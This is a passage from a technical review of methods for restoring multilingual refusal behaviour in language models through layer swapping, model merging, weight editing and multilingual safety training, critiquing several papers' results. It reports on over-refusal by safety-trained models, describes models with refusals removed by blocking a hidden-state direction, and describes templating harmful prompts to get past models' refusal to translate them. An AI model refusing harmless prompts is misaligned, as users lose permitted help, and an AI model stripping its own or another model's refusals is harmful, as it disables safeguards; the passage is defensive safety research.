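The method starts from a ratio that also appeared among the checks before merging: the size of an expert's change to a module, divided by the size of the module's base weights. Call it $n_{l,m}$ for module $m$ of layer $l$. Comparing these ratios directly would mostly show which expert trained harder, so Shin and Hwang divide each one by the expert's total over all modules:

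$$p_{l,m}^{e} = \frac{n_{l,m}^{e}}{N^{e}}$$

Here $e$ is either the safety expert or the language expert, and $N^{e}$ is the sum of that expert's ratios. The results are shares that add up to 1 for each expert. With $d_{l,m} = p_{l,m}^{\text{safe}} - p_{l,m}^{\text{lang}}$, the merged module is

$$\theta^{\text{merged}}_{l,m} = \begin{cases} \theta^{\text{safe}}_{l,m} & \text{if } d_{l,m} > \tau \\[4pt] \theta^{\text{lang}}_{l,m} & \text{if } d_{l,m} < -\tau \\[4pt] \alpha\,\theta^{\text{safe}}_{l,m} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{lang}}_{l,m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

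Their threshold τ is 0.001 and their blending weight α is 0.5, an equal average.

A model with 32 layers has 64 modules, so the average share is 1/64, or about 0.0156. Three modules might come out like this:

| Safety share | Language share | Difference | Merged module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0180 | 0.0150 | +0.0030 | Safety expert's |
| 0.0158 | 0.0152 | +0.0006 | Half of each |
| 0.0120 | 0.0170 | −0.0050 | Language expert's |

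In the module-wise version, the threshold is only 6.4% of the average share, so a model with a slightly larger share can supply the whole module. The layer-wise version uses the same threshold but computes one share per layer and moves whole layers.

The shares don't depend on the overall size of an expert's changes, so doubling all of the language expert's changes would not alter the selection. This means a lightly trained safety expert can still have the larger share in some modules when the language expert is heavily trained. But both experts' shares add up to the same total, so if the safety expert has the larger share in some modules, the language expert must have the larger share in others. Even a safety expert that learned nothing useful would have the larger share in some modules, and the merge would still take those modules from it.

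The method also assumes that the parts with the largest changes matter most, which may not hold. The last layers of Bandarkar and colleagues' maths experts changed a great deal, but the researchers could reset them without losing the gain in maths. Shin and Hwang's selection uses only the weights and never runs a prompt through the models, although Lemofouet and colleagues' review describes it as activation analysis. It therefore takes little compute, and a developer needs no harmful prompts in Swahili to apply it, but it doesn't check whether the chosen layers produce refusals.

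The published algorithm covers only attention and feed-forward modules, so a developer has to decide separately where the embedding and output tables come from, as with a fixed swap.

### Training and testing the experts

Shin and Hwang built one set of experts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another from Qwen3-8B. They trained each language expert on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions from public datasets, and the safety experts on Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 English examples. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for the safety experts and lower for the language experts: 6 × 10⁻⁷ for Swahili, 6 × 10⁻⁶ for Korean on Llama, and 10⁻⁶ for the rest.

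The harmful prompts came from MultiJail. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 315 English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages, including Korean, Bengali and Swahili. MultiJail doesn't include Telugu, so Shin and Hwang translated the English prompts with GPT-4o. They did the same for Korean, even though MultiJail has a human translation, so their Korean rates are not directly comparable with other MultiJail results.

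Most of the test prompts also come from the same source as the training data. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the 315 test prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Bianchi's group drew its 2,000 training questions at random from the same dataset. Shin and Hwang describe no check for duplicates. Even without duplicates, the safety experts were tested on the kind of question they were trained on, and they might do worse on harmful requests from another source.

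Two judge models labelled the responses: Google's Gemma 3 27B, using the instructions written for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier. For the fixed swap, Shin and Hwang took layers from the language expert, using the bottom eight and top four on Llama and the bottom four and top eight on Qwen.

### Results on harmful prompts

These are the unsafe-response rates in percent, with Gemma's verdict first and Qwen3Guard's second:

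| | Base | Language expert | Safety expert | Fixed swap | Layer-wise | Module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | | | | | | |
| Korean | 37.8 / 36.1 | 57.9 / 54.8 | 11.8 / 12.4 | 23.6 / 21.7 | 12.8 / 11.8 | 15.8 / 15.6 |
| Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 20.0 / 16.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 32.0 / 22.3 |
| Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 33.4 / 10.3 | 40.8 / 14.9 | 48.8 / 13.6 | 44.3 / 13.1 |
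| Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 31.5 / 24.9 | 34.2 / 25.2 | 32.6 / 24.5 | 33.5 / 26.4 |
| Average | 46.0 / 32.6 | 53.9 / 37.8 | 24.2 / 16.0 | 31.5 / 21.2 | 31.4 / 18.7 | 31.4 / 19.3 |
| **Qwen** | | | | | | |
| Korean | 10.7 / 11.0 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 6.4 / 6.8 | 6.6 / 8.6 |
| Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 31.5 / 14.4 | 31.0 / 15.4 | 26.3 / 15.7 | 29.7 / 15.4 |
| Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.8 / 31.4 | 74.8 / 29.5 | 74.3 / 29.9 | 73.0 / 29.4 |
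| Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 51.2 / 34.3 | 47.1 / 34.5 | 45.5 / 33.7 | 48.4 / 33.7 |
| Average | 41.4 / 22.2 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 41.3 / 21.6 | 40.0 / 21.5 | 38.1 / 21.5 | 39.4 / 21.8 |

The most striking result was for Llama in Korean, where language training raised the unsafe-response rate from 37.8% to 57.9% and layer-wise selection lowered it to 12.8%. If the merge had only removed the damage from language training, the rate should have returned to about 38%, so refusals learned from English examples must have carried over to Korean prompts. The fixed swap also ended well below the base model, at 23.6%. In Bengali and Telugu, every swap on Llama was safer than the base model under both judges. These results show that swapping layers can transfer refusals to another language, which the maths experiments had left open.

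The Swahili results are harder to interpret. Gemma labelled 55.9% of the Llama base model's Swahili responses unsafe, while Qwen3Guard labelled 14.7% unsafe. Layer-wise selection lowered the unsafe rate by 7.1 points under Gemma's labels but by 1.1 points, or three or four prompts, under Qwen3Guard's. Both judges agreed with human labels less often in Swahili than in any other language, so neither figure is very reliable.

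On Qwen, the merges did little more than restore the base model's safety. Layer-wise selection cut the average rate from the language experts' 51.9% to 38.1%, compared with 41.4% for the base model. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the averages were 21.5% for the merge and 22.2% for the base. More than two-thirds of the improvement over the language experts came from Korean, where the base model had been fairly safe before language training severely damaged its safety. Swahili was no safer after the merge (74.3%) than before any training (72.9%), because the Qwen safety expert rarely refused in Swahili and so had almost no safety behavior to transfer.

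Shin and Hwang did not merge the language experts with the untouched base, which would have shown how much the safety expert added. This comparison is less important for Llama, because of the drop below the base level, than for Qwen. When scored by Gemma, the layer-wise merges were four to six points below the base in Korean, Bengali and Telugu, but when scored by Qwen3Guard, the drop was that large only in Korean. Shin and Hwang also didn't test the merged models in English, where the safety experts had very low rates (0.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen).

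### Which kinds of harm improved

An appendix compares the Llama base with the module-wise merges in 18 categories of harm. No category got worse in Korean, Bengali or Telugu, but the Korean merge was no safer than the base on adult content, discrimination or fraud, and the Bengali merge was no safer on self-harm.

Swahili had five regressions:

| Category | Change in safety, Swahili | Probable number of prompts |
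|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | −10.3 | 3 of 29 |
| Weapons | −9.1 | 2 of 22 |
| Substance abuse | −5.3 | 1 of 19 |
| Discrimination | −3.9 | 2 of 51 |
| Bullying | −2.9 | 1 of 34 |

These figures are almost certainly changes in the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response, although Shin and Hwang call them relative improvements. In each category, the values for all four languages are multiples of the same small fraction (1/29 for misinformation, for example). The last column is based on this reading. A difference of one to three prompts in a category could easily be chance, and so could some of the improvements. Telugu's gain of 62.5 points on self-harm, the largest in the table, would be five prompts out of eight.

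### How much the selection adds to a fixed swap

Shin and Hwang report that layer-wise selection beat the fixed swap in 14 of 20 evaluations, with one tie. Four of the 20 are averages of the others, and without them layer-wise selection has 11 wins and 5 losses. The remaining 16 are not independent, because two judges each scored the same eight combinations of model and language. Layer-wise selection was safer under both judges in four combinations, the fixed swap was safer under both in one, and the judges disagreed about the other three.

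Under Gemma, the average rates on Llama were nearly identical, at 31.4% and 31.5%. Layer-wise selection was 10.8 points better in Korean but 8.0 points worse in Swahili and 3.9 points worse in Bengali. Under Qwen3Guard it was 2.5 points better on average, mostly because of Korean. A rate near 30% on 315 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of one or two points between merges means little.

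The results across languages don't fit the paper's argument very well. On Llama, language training generally changed the bottom and top layers relatively more, and safety training the middle ones, as a fixed swap assumes. Shin and Hwang report that this pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili, and conclude that those languages need an adaptive method. But layer-wise selection clearly beat the fixed swap only in Korean. In Telugu the two were almost level, and in Bengali the fixed swap was safer under both judges, as it was in Swahili under Gemma. When the two experts' changes are spread similarly across the layers, comparing shares may do little to show which layers matter. If the two experts' shares are nearly equal in every layer, the method blends all the layers and becomes plain averaging.

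Choosing separately for attention and feed-forward modules did not make the merges safer either. The module-wise merges had average rates equal to or slightly higher than the layer-wise ones on both models, under both judges. Excluding averages, they were safer than the fixed swap in ten comparisons, less safe in five and tied in one. The weight changes for Bengali on Llama had given some reason to expect an improvement. Language training had changed the attention modules relatively more in the lower and upper layers, and the feed-forward modules mainly in the upper ones, while the safety expert's feed-forward changes shrank with depth.

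Moving the fixed boundaries had a larger effect. Shin and Hwang tried nine divisions on one model and language, and the scores match those of Llama in Bengali. These are the rates according to Qwen3Guard:

| Bottom layers from language expert | Top 2 layers | Top 4 layers | Top 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4% | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 28.9% | 25.7% | 30.2% |

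Layer-wise selection scored 24.8% in the same test and module-wise selection 22.3%. Six of the nine fixed swaps were safer than layer-wise selection, the best by seven points. Choosing the best of nine by its test score overstates its advantage, and the automatic method needs no search. Still, a developer who can test a few divisions might do better with a fixed swap.

The number of top layers hardly mattered, but each additional pair of bottom layers from the language expert raised the rate by three to six points on average. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the safety layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly older model, start at layer 6. Taking six bottom layers from the language expert leaves all the safety layers in place, while taking ten replaces four of them. The fixed swap in the main comparison took eight bottom layers, so it was probably not the strongest version.

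In these divisions, using more layers from the language expert clearly weakened safety but did not clearly improve general ability, although Shin and Hwang see a trade-off between the two. With four top layers from the language expert, the average over three ability tests was 44.1 for six bottom layers, 44.5 for eight and 43.9 for ten. General knowledge scores rose slightly, from 23.5 to 26.0, but guessing would score about 25 on these four-option questions.

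### Other merges and settings

The other merging methods did worse on average. On Llama, with Gemma as the judge, adding task vectors gave 34.9%, TIES 35.5% and DARE 38.0%. Training one model on both datasets, with roughly 35 to 40 language examples for every safety example, gave 38.7%. Of the combinations of safety and language training tested on Qwen, only the fixed, layer-wise and module-wise swaps averaged below the base model under both judges. The paper doesn't list its settings for TIES or DARE, and both methods' results depend heavily on their settings.

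The TIES average obscures a difference between Korean and three other languages. On Llama, with Gemma as the judge, the TIES merges were safer than the layer-wise ones in Bengali (28.6%), Swahili (39.7%) and Telugu (31.1%), but the Korean TIES merge reached 42.5%, worse than the base. Learning rates may explain this. The Korean Llama expert was trained at six times the Bengali and Telugu rate and ten times the Swahili rate, so its weights probably changed much more. When two experts' changes have opposite signs, TIES keeps the larger one, which would often have been the Korean expert's. Selection by shares ignores that difference in size, which may be why it did so well in Korean and had no advantage elsewhere. If so, comparing the size of the two experts' changes before merging would help a developer choose between the methods.

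Shin and Hwang also compared a threshold of 0.001 with a threshold of zero, which turns off blending so that every layer or module comes whole from one expert. They write that 0.001 was consistently better, but in their 12 comparisons of ability-test scores it was better in nine, equal in one and worse in two, and the largest difference was 1.8 points. The paper gives no unsafe-response rates for the zero threshold, so the effect of blending on refusals is unknown. Changing the blending weight moved the Bengali unsafe-response rates by only a few points and, on Qwen, not in a consistent direction.

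### Language ability and the safety expert as a rival

A merge is worth making only if it beats both of the models that went into it on something the developer needs. The strongest rival here is the English safety expert on its own. The table shows Llama's averages over the languages tested, with Gemma as the judge. MMMLU is a test of general knowledge (without Telugu), BELEBELE of reading comprehension and MGSM of school maths:

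| Llama model | Unsafe responses | MMMLU | BELEBELE | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.0% | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Language experts | 53.9% | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| Safety expert | 24.2% | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Fixed swap | 31.5% | 35.4 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| Layer-wise | 31.4% | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Module-wise | 31.4% | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |

The safety expert scored 7.2 points better than layer-wise selection on safety and 1.4 to 2 points worse on the ability tests, a trade-off many developers would accept. Even in Korean, the best case for merging, the layer-wise merge and the safety expert were within about a point of each other on harmful prompts, general knowledge and reading. The merge led by 1.6 points in maths, or four problems out of 250.

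The case for merging is a little better on Qwen. Layer-wise selection averaged 38.1% under Gemma, compared with 41.3% for the safety expert, although there was no real difference under Qwen3Guard. The two models had nearly the same general knowledge and reading scores, and the merged model scored 1.2 points higher in maths.

This test of merging is limited because the language experts had so little to contribute. On Llama, they scored below the base model in general knowledge and maths. On Qwen, they scored above it by only 0.3 and 1.0 points respectively. In reading, language training improved Llama's average by 1.2 points. The gain looks like about six points in the paper because it lists the base model's average as 50.1, but the four scores behind that average (68.1, 55.8, 49.3 and 47.2) have a mean of 55.1. A language expert that had clearly learned the language, such as one from continued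 pretraining, would make for a much more informative test.

Some of the ability scores are also poor measures of ability. In Bengali, the Qwen base scored 17.4 on general knowledge. Guessing among four options would give 25, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form. The layer-wise merge scored 24.4, and this increase accounts for practically all of its gain in average general knowledge over the base. Shin and Hwang also count wins on these tests and write that module-wise selection outperformed the fixed swap in 68% of cases, but that figure includes ties. By their count, it won 13 of 22 comparisons, or 59%.

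None of the three tests requires the model to write well in the target language, which is where a language expert might be most useful. In one of the paper's examples of an improved response, the models were asked in Swahili how someone could damage a colleague's reputation. The Llama base listed methods. The merged model's reply begins, roughly, "No, I can provide information about ways to harm or harm a person", and then offers advice on respectful workplaces. A judge model can reasonably label this reply safe even though a Swahili speaker would find it confusing.

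Shin and Hwang also didn't measure over-refusal, and there are good reasons to expect some. The same 2,000 examples made Bianchi's model overcautious even when mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions, and Shin and Hwang don't mention using any ordinary instructions to train their safety expert. They started from a finished chat model, which may have held up better than Bianchi's raw LLaMA. But an expert that refused too readily would score very well on MultiJail, and so would any merged model that inherited the habit. The ability tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because few models refuse school maths problems as harmful.

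This also complicates the comparison with the safety expert. If its unsafe-response rate is low partly because it refuses harmless prompts too, a merge with a somewhat higher rate could be the better model. Testing both on a few hundred harmless prompts in each language would have shown whether the expert refuses too much.

### Editing smaller sets of weights

Whole layers and modules are coarse units if refusals depend on only a few weights in each. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* starts from that assumption. Its method works on a single model and needs no experts, but it does need harmful and harmless prompts, which the researchers machine-translated. They first look for safety neurons, meaning units in the feed-forward modules that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They then calculate a change $\Delta W$ to those units' weights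 that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here $X_{\text{harm}}$ holds the inputs that reach the module from harmful prompts in a language such as Bengali, and $D$ is the gap between the units' response to those prompts and their response to the English versions. The first term closes that gap, the second limits the effect on harmless prompts ($X_{\text{safe}}$), and the third keeps the change small. A formula gives the solution directly, so the edit needs no training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced unsafe Bengali responses from 98 to 60 out of 313. MPO, a trained alternative that teaches the model to prefer safe replies as strongly in other languages as in English, reduced them to 25, and combining the two reduced them to 11. MPO did better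 on average for all five Qwen models, and the edit did better for both Llama models, though the edit made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. The researchers checked for side effects only with maths and knowledge tests, so they could have missed over-refusal despite the term for harmless prompts.

They also found that low-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with English than high-resource languages do. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) focuses on the shared neurons. It reports that suppressing this small set weakens safety across the lower-resource languages together, and proposes training only those neurons.

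Soteria, Banerjee and colleagues' method based on subtracting a harm vector, selects attention heads by experiment instead of by how much their weights changed. The researchers give the model a few worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that it tends to get the next question wrong. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly answered examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The tasks are ordinary ones, such as antonyms and capital cities, translated into each language, so the procedure finds heads that matter for working in Bengali, for example, whether or not they matter for refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest heads for high- and medium-resource languages were mostly in layers 12 to 20, but those for low-resource languages were in layers 28 to 31, the same four top layers that Shin and Hwang's fixed swap took from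 the language expert. With heads chosen separately for each language, Llama's unsafe-response rate on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, fell from 13% to 8% in Bengali and from 11% to 7% in Telugu, compared with 12% to 5% in English. Results were less dependable when the same heads were used for all languages, and Phi-3.5 became less safe in five of 12 languages on one set of prompts. General ability barely changed on two standard benchmarks, but Banerjee and colleagues report no separate scores for ability in languages other than English and no test of harmless prompts.

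## Merging compared with training on mixed data

Training on mixed data is the simplest alternative to merging, since it doesn't require matching experts, a scaling factor or a choice of layers. It did worse than layer swapping in Shin and Hwang's tests, but the baseline may have been weak because their mixed data contained so few safety examples.

Aakanksha and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared the two approaches much more thoroughly. They started from a checkpoint of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that Cohere had not optimised for safety, and worked in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The general data came from 10,000 English prompts translated into the other five languages. For the safety data, they used human-written attack prompts in several languages as seeds to generate more prompts with safe replies.

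They then trained models on three mixes, containing 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. They used the 15% mix as their baseline because they considered it closest to real practice. For the merges, they combined the 0% and 100% models.

Both of these experts learned from all six languages, so the study compares two ways of balancing safety data against general data. It doesn't test whether refusals learned in English carry over to a language expert, which is the harder problem for a developer working in Swahili.

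### Reading the scores

GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The researchers report the change relative to the base model:

$$\text{change in harm} = \frac{h_{\text{model}} - h_{\text{base}}}{h_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $h$ is the share of harmful responses. If the base model gave harmful responses to 40% of the prompts, a change of −54.7% would bring that down to 18.1%, and a change of −65.1% would bring it down to 14.0%. If the base rate were only 10%, the same changes would bring it down to 4.5% and 3.5%. The paper doesn't give the base rate, so a ten-point gap between two models' scores could be large or small in practice.

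GPT-4 judged general performance by comparing each model's replies with the base model's on 200 ordinary prompts per language. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the base model's. With 1,200 comparisons in total, a win rate near 75% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points if the comparisons were independent. The true error is probably larger because the same 200 prompts are used in every language.

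The researchers ran everything twice, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example replies, and once with DPO. These are the averages over the six languages:

| Model | Harm removed, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm removed, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety data | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% safety data | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
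| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

The paper's summary reports gains over data mixing of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. The two gains come from different merges, and each merge did worse than data mixing on the other measure. The linear SFT merge had a win rate 8.6 points higher than data mixing but reduced harm by 7.5 points less. The TIES merge of DPO models reduced harm by 10.4 points more than data mixing, but its win rate was 7.4 points lower.

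SLERP was the only merging method that beat training on mixed data in both safety and win rate, with both SFT and DPO. With DPO, it reduced harm by 3.1 points more than mixed-data training did, and its win rate was 7.0 points higher. With SFT, its safety gain over mixed-data training was 1.6 points, although one of the paper's tables lists 1.2. The gains in win rate are well outside the margin of error, but the safety gains are small enough that a different set of prompts might reverse them.

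### SFT and DPO experts

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better with DPO models than with SFT models. With SFT, three of the four merges were less safe than the model trained on mixed data, while with DPO only the linear merge was. However, every merge except TIES removed almost exactly the same share of harm with DPO as with SFT. DARE-TIES moved from just below the mixed-data model to just above it only because that model did about two points worse with DPO.

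DPO did improve the general performance of two merges. SLERP's win rate rose from 72.6% to 78.0%, and DARE-TIES's rose from 70.0% to 78.5%.

TIES went from the least safe merge to the safest. It keeps the larger of two conflicting changes, so it may have become safer because DPO made the safety expert's changes larger than the general expert's. That wouldn't explain why the merged model's win rate fell to 63.6%, below those of both models it combined.

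### English and the other five languages

The averages obscure a sharp difference between English and the rest. This is the harm removed by the DPO models:

| DPO model | English | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% safety data | 59.1% | 34.8% |
| 15% safety data | 68.8% | 51.2% |
| 100% safety data | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| Linear merge | 33.4% | 51.6% |
| SLERP merge | 56.1% | 58.2% |
| TIES merge | 59.7% | 66.2% |
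| DARE-TIES merge | 53.2% | 56.4% |

In English, every DPO and SFT merge was less safe than the mix. The linear DPO merge trailed the mix by 35.4 points, meaning it gave more than twice as many harmful responses. The paper's text gives this gap as 24.87 points, and its text and tables also differ for several other languages. For example, SLERP's SFT gain in Hindi is 12.14 points in the text, but the table implies 17.8.

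Three of the four DPO merges also removed less harm in English than the model trained without any safety data, so they were less safe than either of the models they combined. This is a bad sign, but the linear merge's English result differs so much from its results in other languages that the run or the table may contain an error.

Outside English, merging looks much better. The linear merge matched the model trained on mixed data, and the other three merges beat it by 5 to 15 points. TIES was about as safe as the safety expert. This is encouraging for someone building a Hindi model, as long as they also test it in English, because its users will probably write in English too.

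### Were the baselines fair?

With DPO, the model trained only on safety data reduced harm by 13.5 points more than the mix with 15% safety data, and its win rate was four points higher. This suggests that 15% was too little for this setup, and a mix with 30% or 50% might have closed the gap with the merges. An equal merge gives the safety expert half the weight, so a mix with 50% safety data would have been a natural comparison.

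Oddly, training on safety data alone improved replies to ordinary prompts more than training on general data did. Perhaps the generated safe replies were better written than the translated general ones, and GPT-4 scored the better writing higher. As in Shin and Hwang's tests, the safety expert was competitive with the merges. It reduced harm by 10.4 points more than SLERP did, but its win rate was three points lower.

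The researchers also tried more settings for the merges than for training on mixed data. They searched over five blend ratios, and most of the merges could also vary the ratio with depth. They tried only three data mixes and used one as the baseline. They don't mention using separate prompts for the search, so some of the merges' advantage may come from choosing settings that happened to suit the test.

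The paper's experiment with varying the safety expert's weight in linear merging adds to the doubt. It reports that the merged model was safer than the one trained on the 15% mix, even with a weight as low as 0.3. In the main results, however, linear merging is less safe than the mix for both SFT and DPO. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Shin and Hwang's mixed-data baseline was even weaker because safety examples made up less than 3% of its training data. Repeating the safety examples five times would have raised that share to about 12%. Training on mixed data also requires one learning rate for all examples, whereas they trained their separate safety expert at a higher rate than any of the language experts.

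Two comparisons outside safety research are fairer because the merged and mixed models learned from the same data. In Alexandrov and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments and Bandarkar and Peng's maths experiments, merging beat joint training by only 1.0 to 2.3 points. I expect a well-tuned mix would reduce merging's advantage on safety to about that size, but nobody has tested this.

### Merging by language

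Aakanksha and colleagues also divided the data by language instead of by purpose. They trained six SFT models, one per language, each on 15% safety data and 85% general data, and merged them with TIES. Compared with one model trained on the same mix in all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and raised the win rate by up to 3.8 points.

TIES had been the least safe method for merging the SFT safety expert with the general expert. One likely reason for the change is that all six models had learned to refuse. Their safety changes probably agreed at many weights, and where they disagreed, TIES could follow the majority. In the earlier merge, only one of the two models had safety training, so the other's changes could override it.

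Merging only the English, French and Spanish models did better than merging all six, by about two points on safety and six on win rate. The researchers see this as a sign of interference between languages. But these three languages are also closely related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of merging fewer models from the effect of merging more similar languages.

If a developer has even a modest amount of safety data in the target language, it is worth training the language expert on some of it, because the merge then has less damage to undo. This doesn't help a developer who has safety data only in English, unless machine translation of that data is good enough.

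### Preference training after the merge

The order of merging and DPO matters as well. The researchers compared three pipelines, all using SLERP:

| Pipeline | Harm removed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then merge | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT, then DPO, then merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, then merge, then DPO | 61.2% | 74.0% |

They recommend running DPO after the merge. This reduced harm by 3.4 points more than running DPO first, but the win rate was four points lower, so the choice depends on what the developer needs. Running DPO last also takes one preference-training run instead of one for each expert, and it lets the developer try to repair whatever the merge damaged.

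### Safety training in many languages at once

Data mixing requires safety data in the target languages, and the shortage of such data is the main argument for merging. Two 2026 studies weaken that argument because both generated large multilingual safety datasets automatically.

The first study produced the DPO results in 12 European languages discussed near the beginning. Krasnodębska and colleagues built a dataset called RefusEU by having a language model write harmful prompts directly in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. They kept a prompt only if two safety classifiers agreed it was unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a refusal to each prompt, and a version of the same model altered to remove its refusals wrote a harmful reply. This gave 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts per language.

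They trained the two Llama models, again with most of their refusals removed, on four selections of these pairs. These are the unsafe-response rates, averaged over the 12 languages:

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
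| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

According to the paper's table, training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for the larger model but was the worst of the four selections for the smaller one, though the differences for the smaller model are small. The paper nevertheless says that it gave the lowest rates for both models.

The smaller model didn't need data in the target language. After training on English pairs alone, it gave unsafe responses to 6.2% of Latvian prompts, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian pairs. However, English-only training also made it reply less often in the prompt's language. Transfer from Latvian to English was poor, and the Latvian-trained model gave unsafe responses to 35% of English prompts.

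These results may not carry over to a model that never learned to refuse. Meta had already given both models safety training, and removing their refusals meant blocking a single direction in their hidden states, so DPO may have partly restored old behaviour rather than taught it from scratch. Because the preferred reply in every training pair is a refusal, the models may also have learned to refuse harmless prompts. A very low rate of unsafe replies to harmful prompts therefore needs to be read together with a test on harmless ones.

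Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, dealt with harmless prompts directly. They also got around language models' frequent refusal to translate harmful prompts, which makes it hard to produce safety data in new languages. They had a model replace the harmful phrases in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance, which left a template harmless enough to translate. The model then filled the blanks in the target language, once with harmful terms and once with innocent ones. A third version used local groups, events and institutions.

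This produced well over a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones. Each harmful prompt has harmless counterparts with nearly the same wording, which Bianchi and colleagues' safety data lacked. Native or fluent speakers who reviewed a sample in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some refusals that the study counts as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable.

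The training itself used mixed data. Refusals made up 10.5% of the mix, answers to harmless prompts from the safety dataset 16%, and general instructions the remaining 73.5%. DPO on the model's own replies followed this SFT stage. For the Swiss open model Apertus, 91% of the DPO pairs trained the model to answer a harmless prompt.

The table shows three chat models before and after the two stages. The first two columns of figures are averages over 60 languages, on prompts derived from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. GSM8K is a test of school maths in English:

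| Model and stage | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
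| After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |

SFT made all three models much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. DPO brought over-refusal down to about its original level in Llama and below it in Apertus, but Olmo still refused almost 20% of harmless prompts. Maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and DPO recovered little of that loss. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data partly caused the drop.

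Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the safety data. After both stages, Llama's unsafe-response rate on translated prompts fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in these languages, almost the same as in the languages it had trained on. Apertus's rate in them fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. However, Apertus improved only slightly in Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%), and Olmo got much worse in Amharic (5.8% to 23.1%) even though Amharic was in the training data.

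Low over-refusal transferred less well to languages absent from training. Llama's average over-refusal rate, calculated from the paper's figures for individual languages, stayed almost level in the training languages, at 4.6% before and 4.8% after. In the 16 absent languages it rose from 4.0% to 6.8%, and it exceeded 13% in Irish, Welsh, Urdu and Icelandic. Some of these rates come from fewer than 30 scored replies. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a model may recognise that a Welsh prompt resembles a harmful one without understanding it well enough to see that it is harmless.

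These results can't be compared directly with the rates for merged models because the judges differ too much. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail, but according to their judge model, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to only 3.3% of the non-English prompts, which leaves almost no room for any method to improve. With Shin and Hwang's two judges, the same model's rates were 46.0% and 32.6% in their four languages.

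Neither study includes a merged model in its main comparisons or teaches a model a new language during safety training. We therefore don't know whether adding the safety data to a large Swahili training run would preserve the model's refusals. It seems likely to help, since ordinary language data contains no refusals.

### Merging in a released model

The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere also used merging in a commercial product, a model with 111 billion parameters and support for 23 languages. Cohere first trained one instruction-following model, then trained six experts from it, one each for code, safety, maths, long documents, answering from retrieved documents, and multilingual use. It averaged the six and trained six new experts from the result, this time with preference training or other reward-based methods. It then averaged those and trained the result further.

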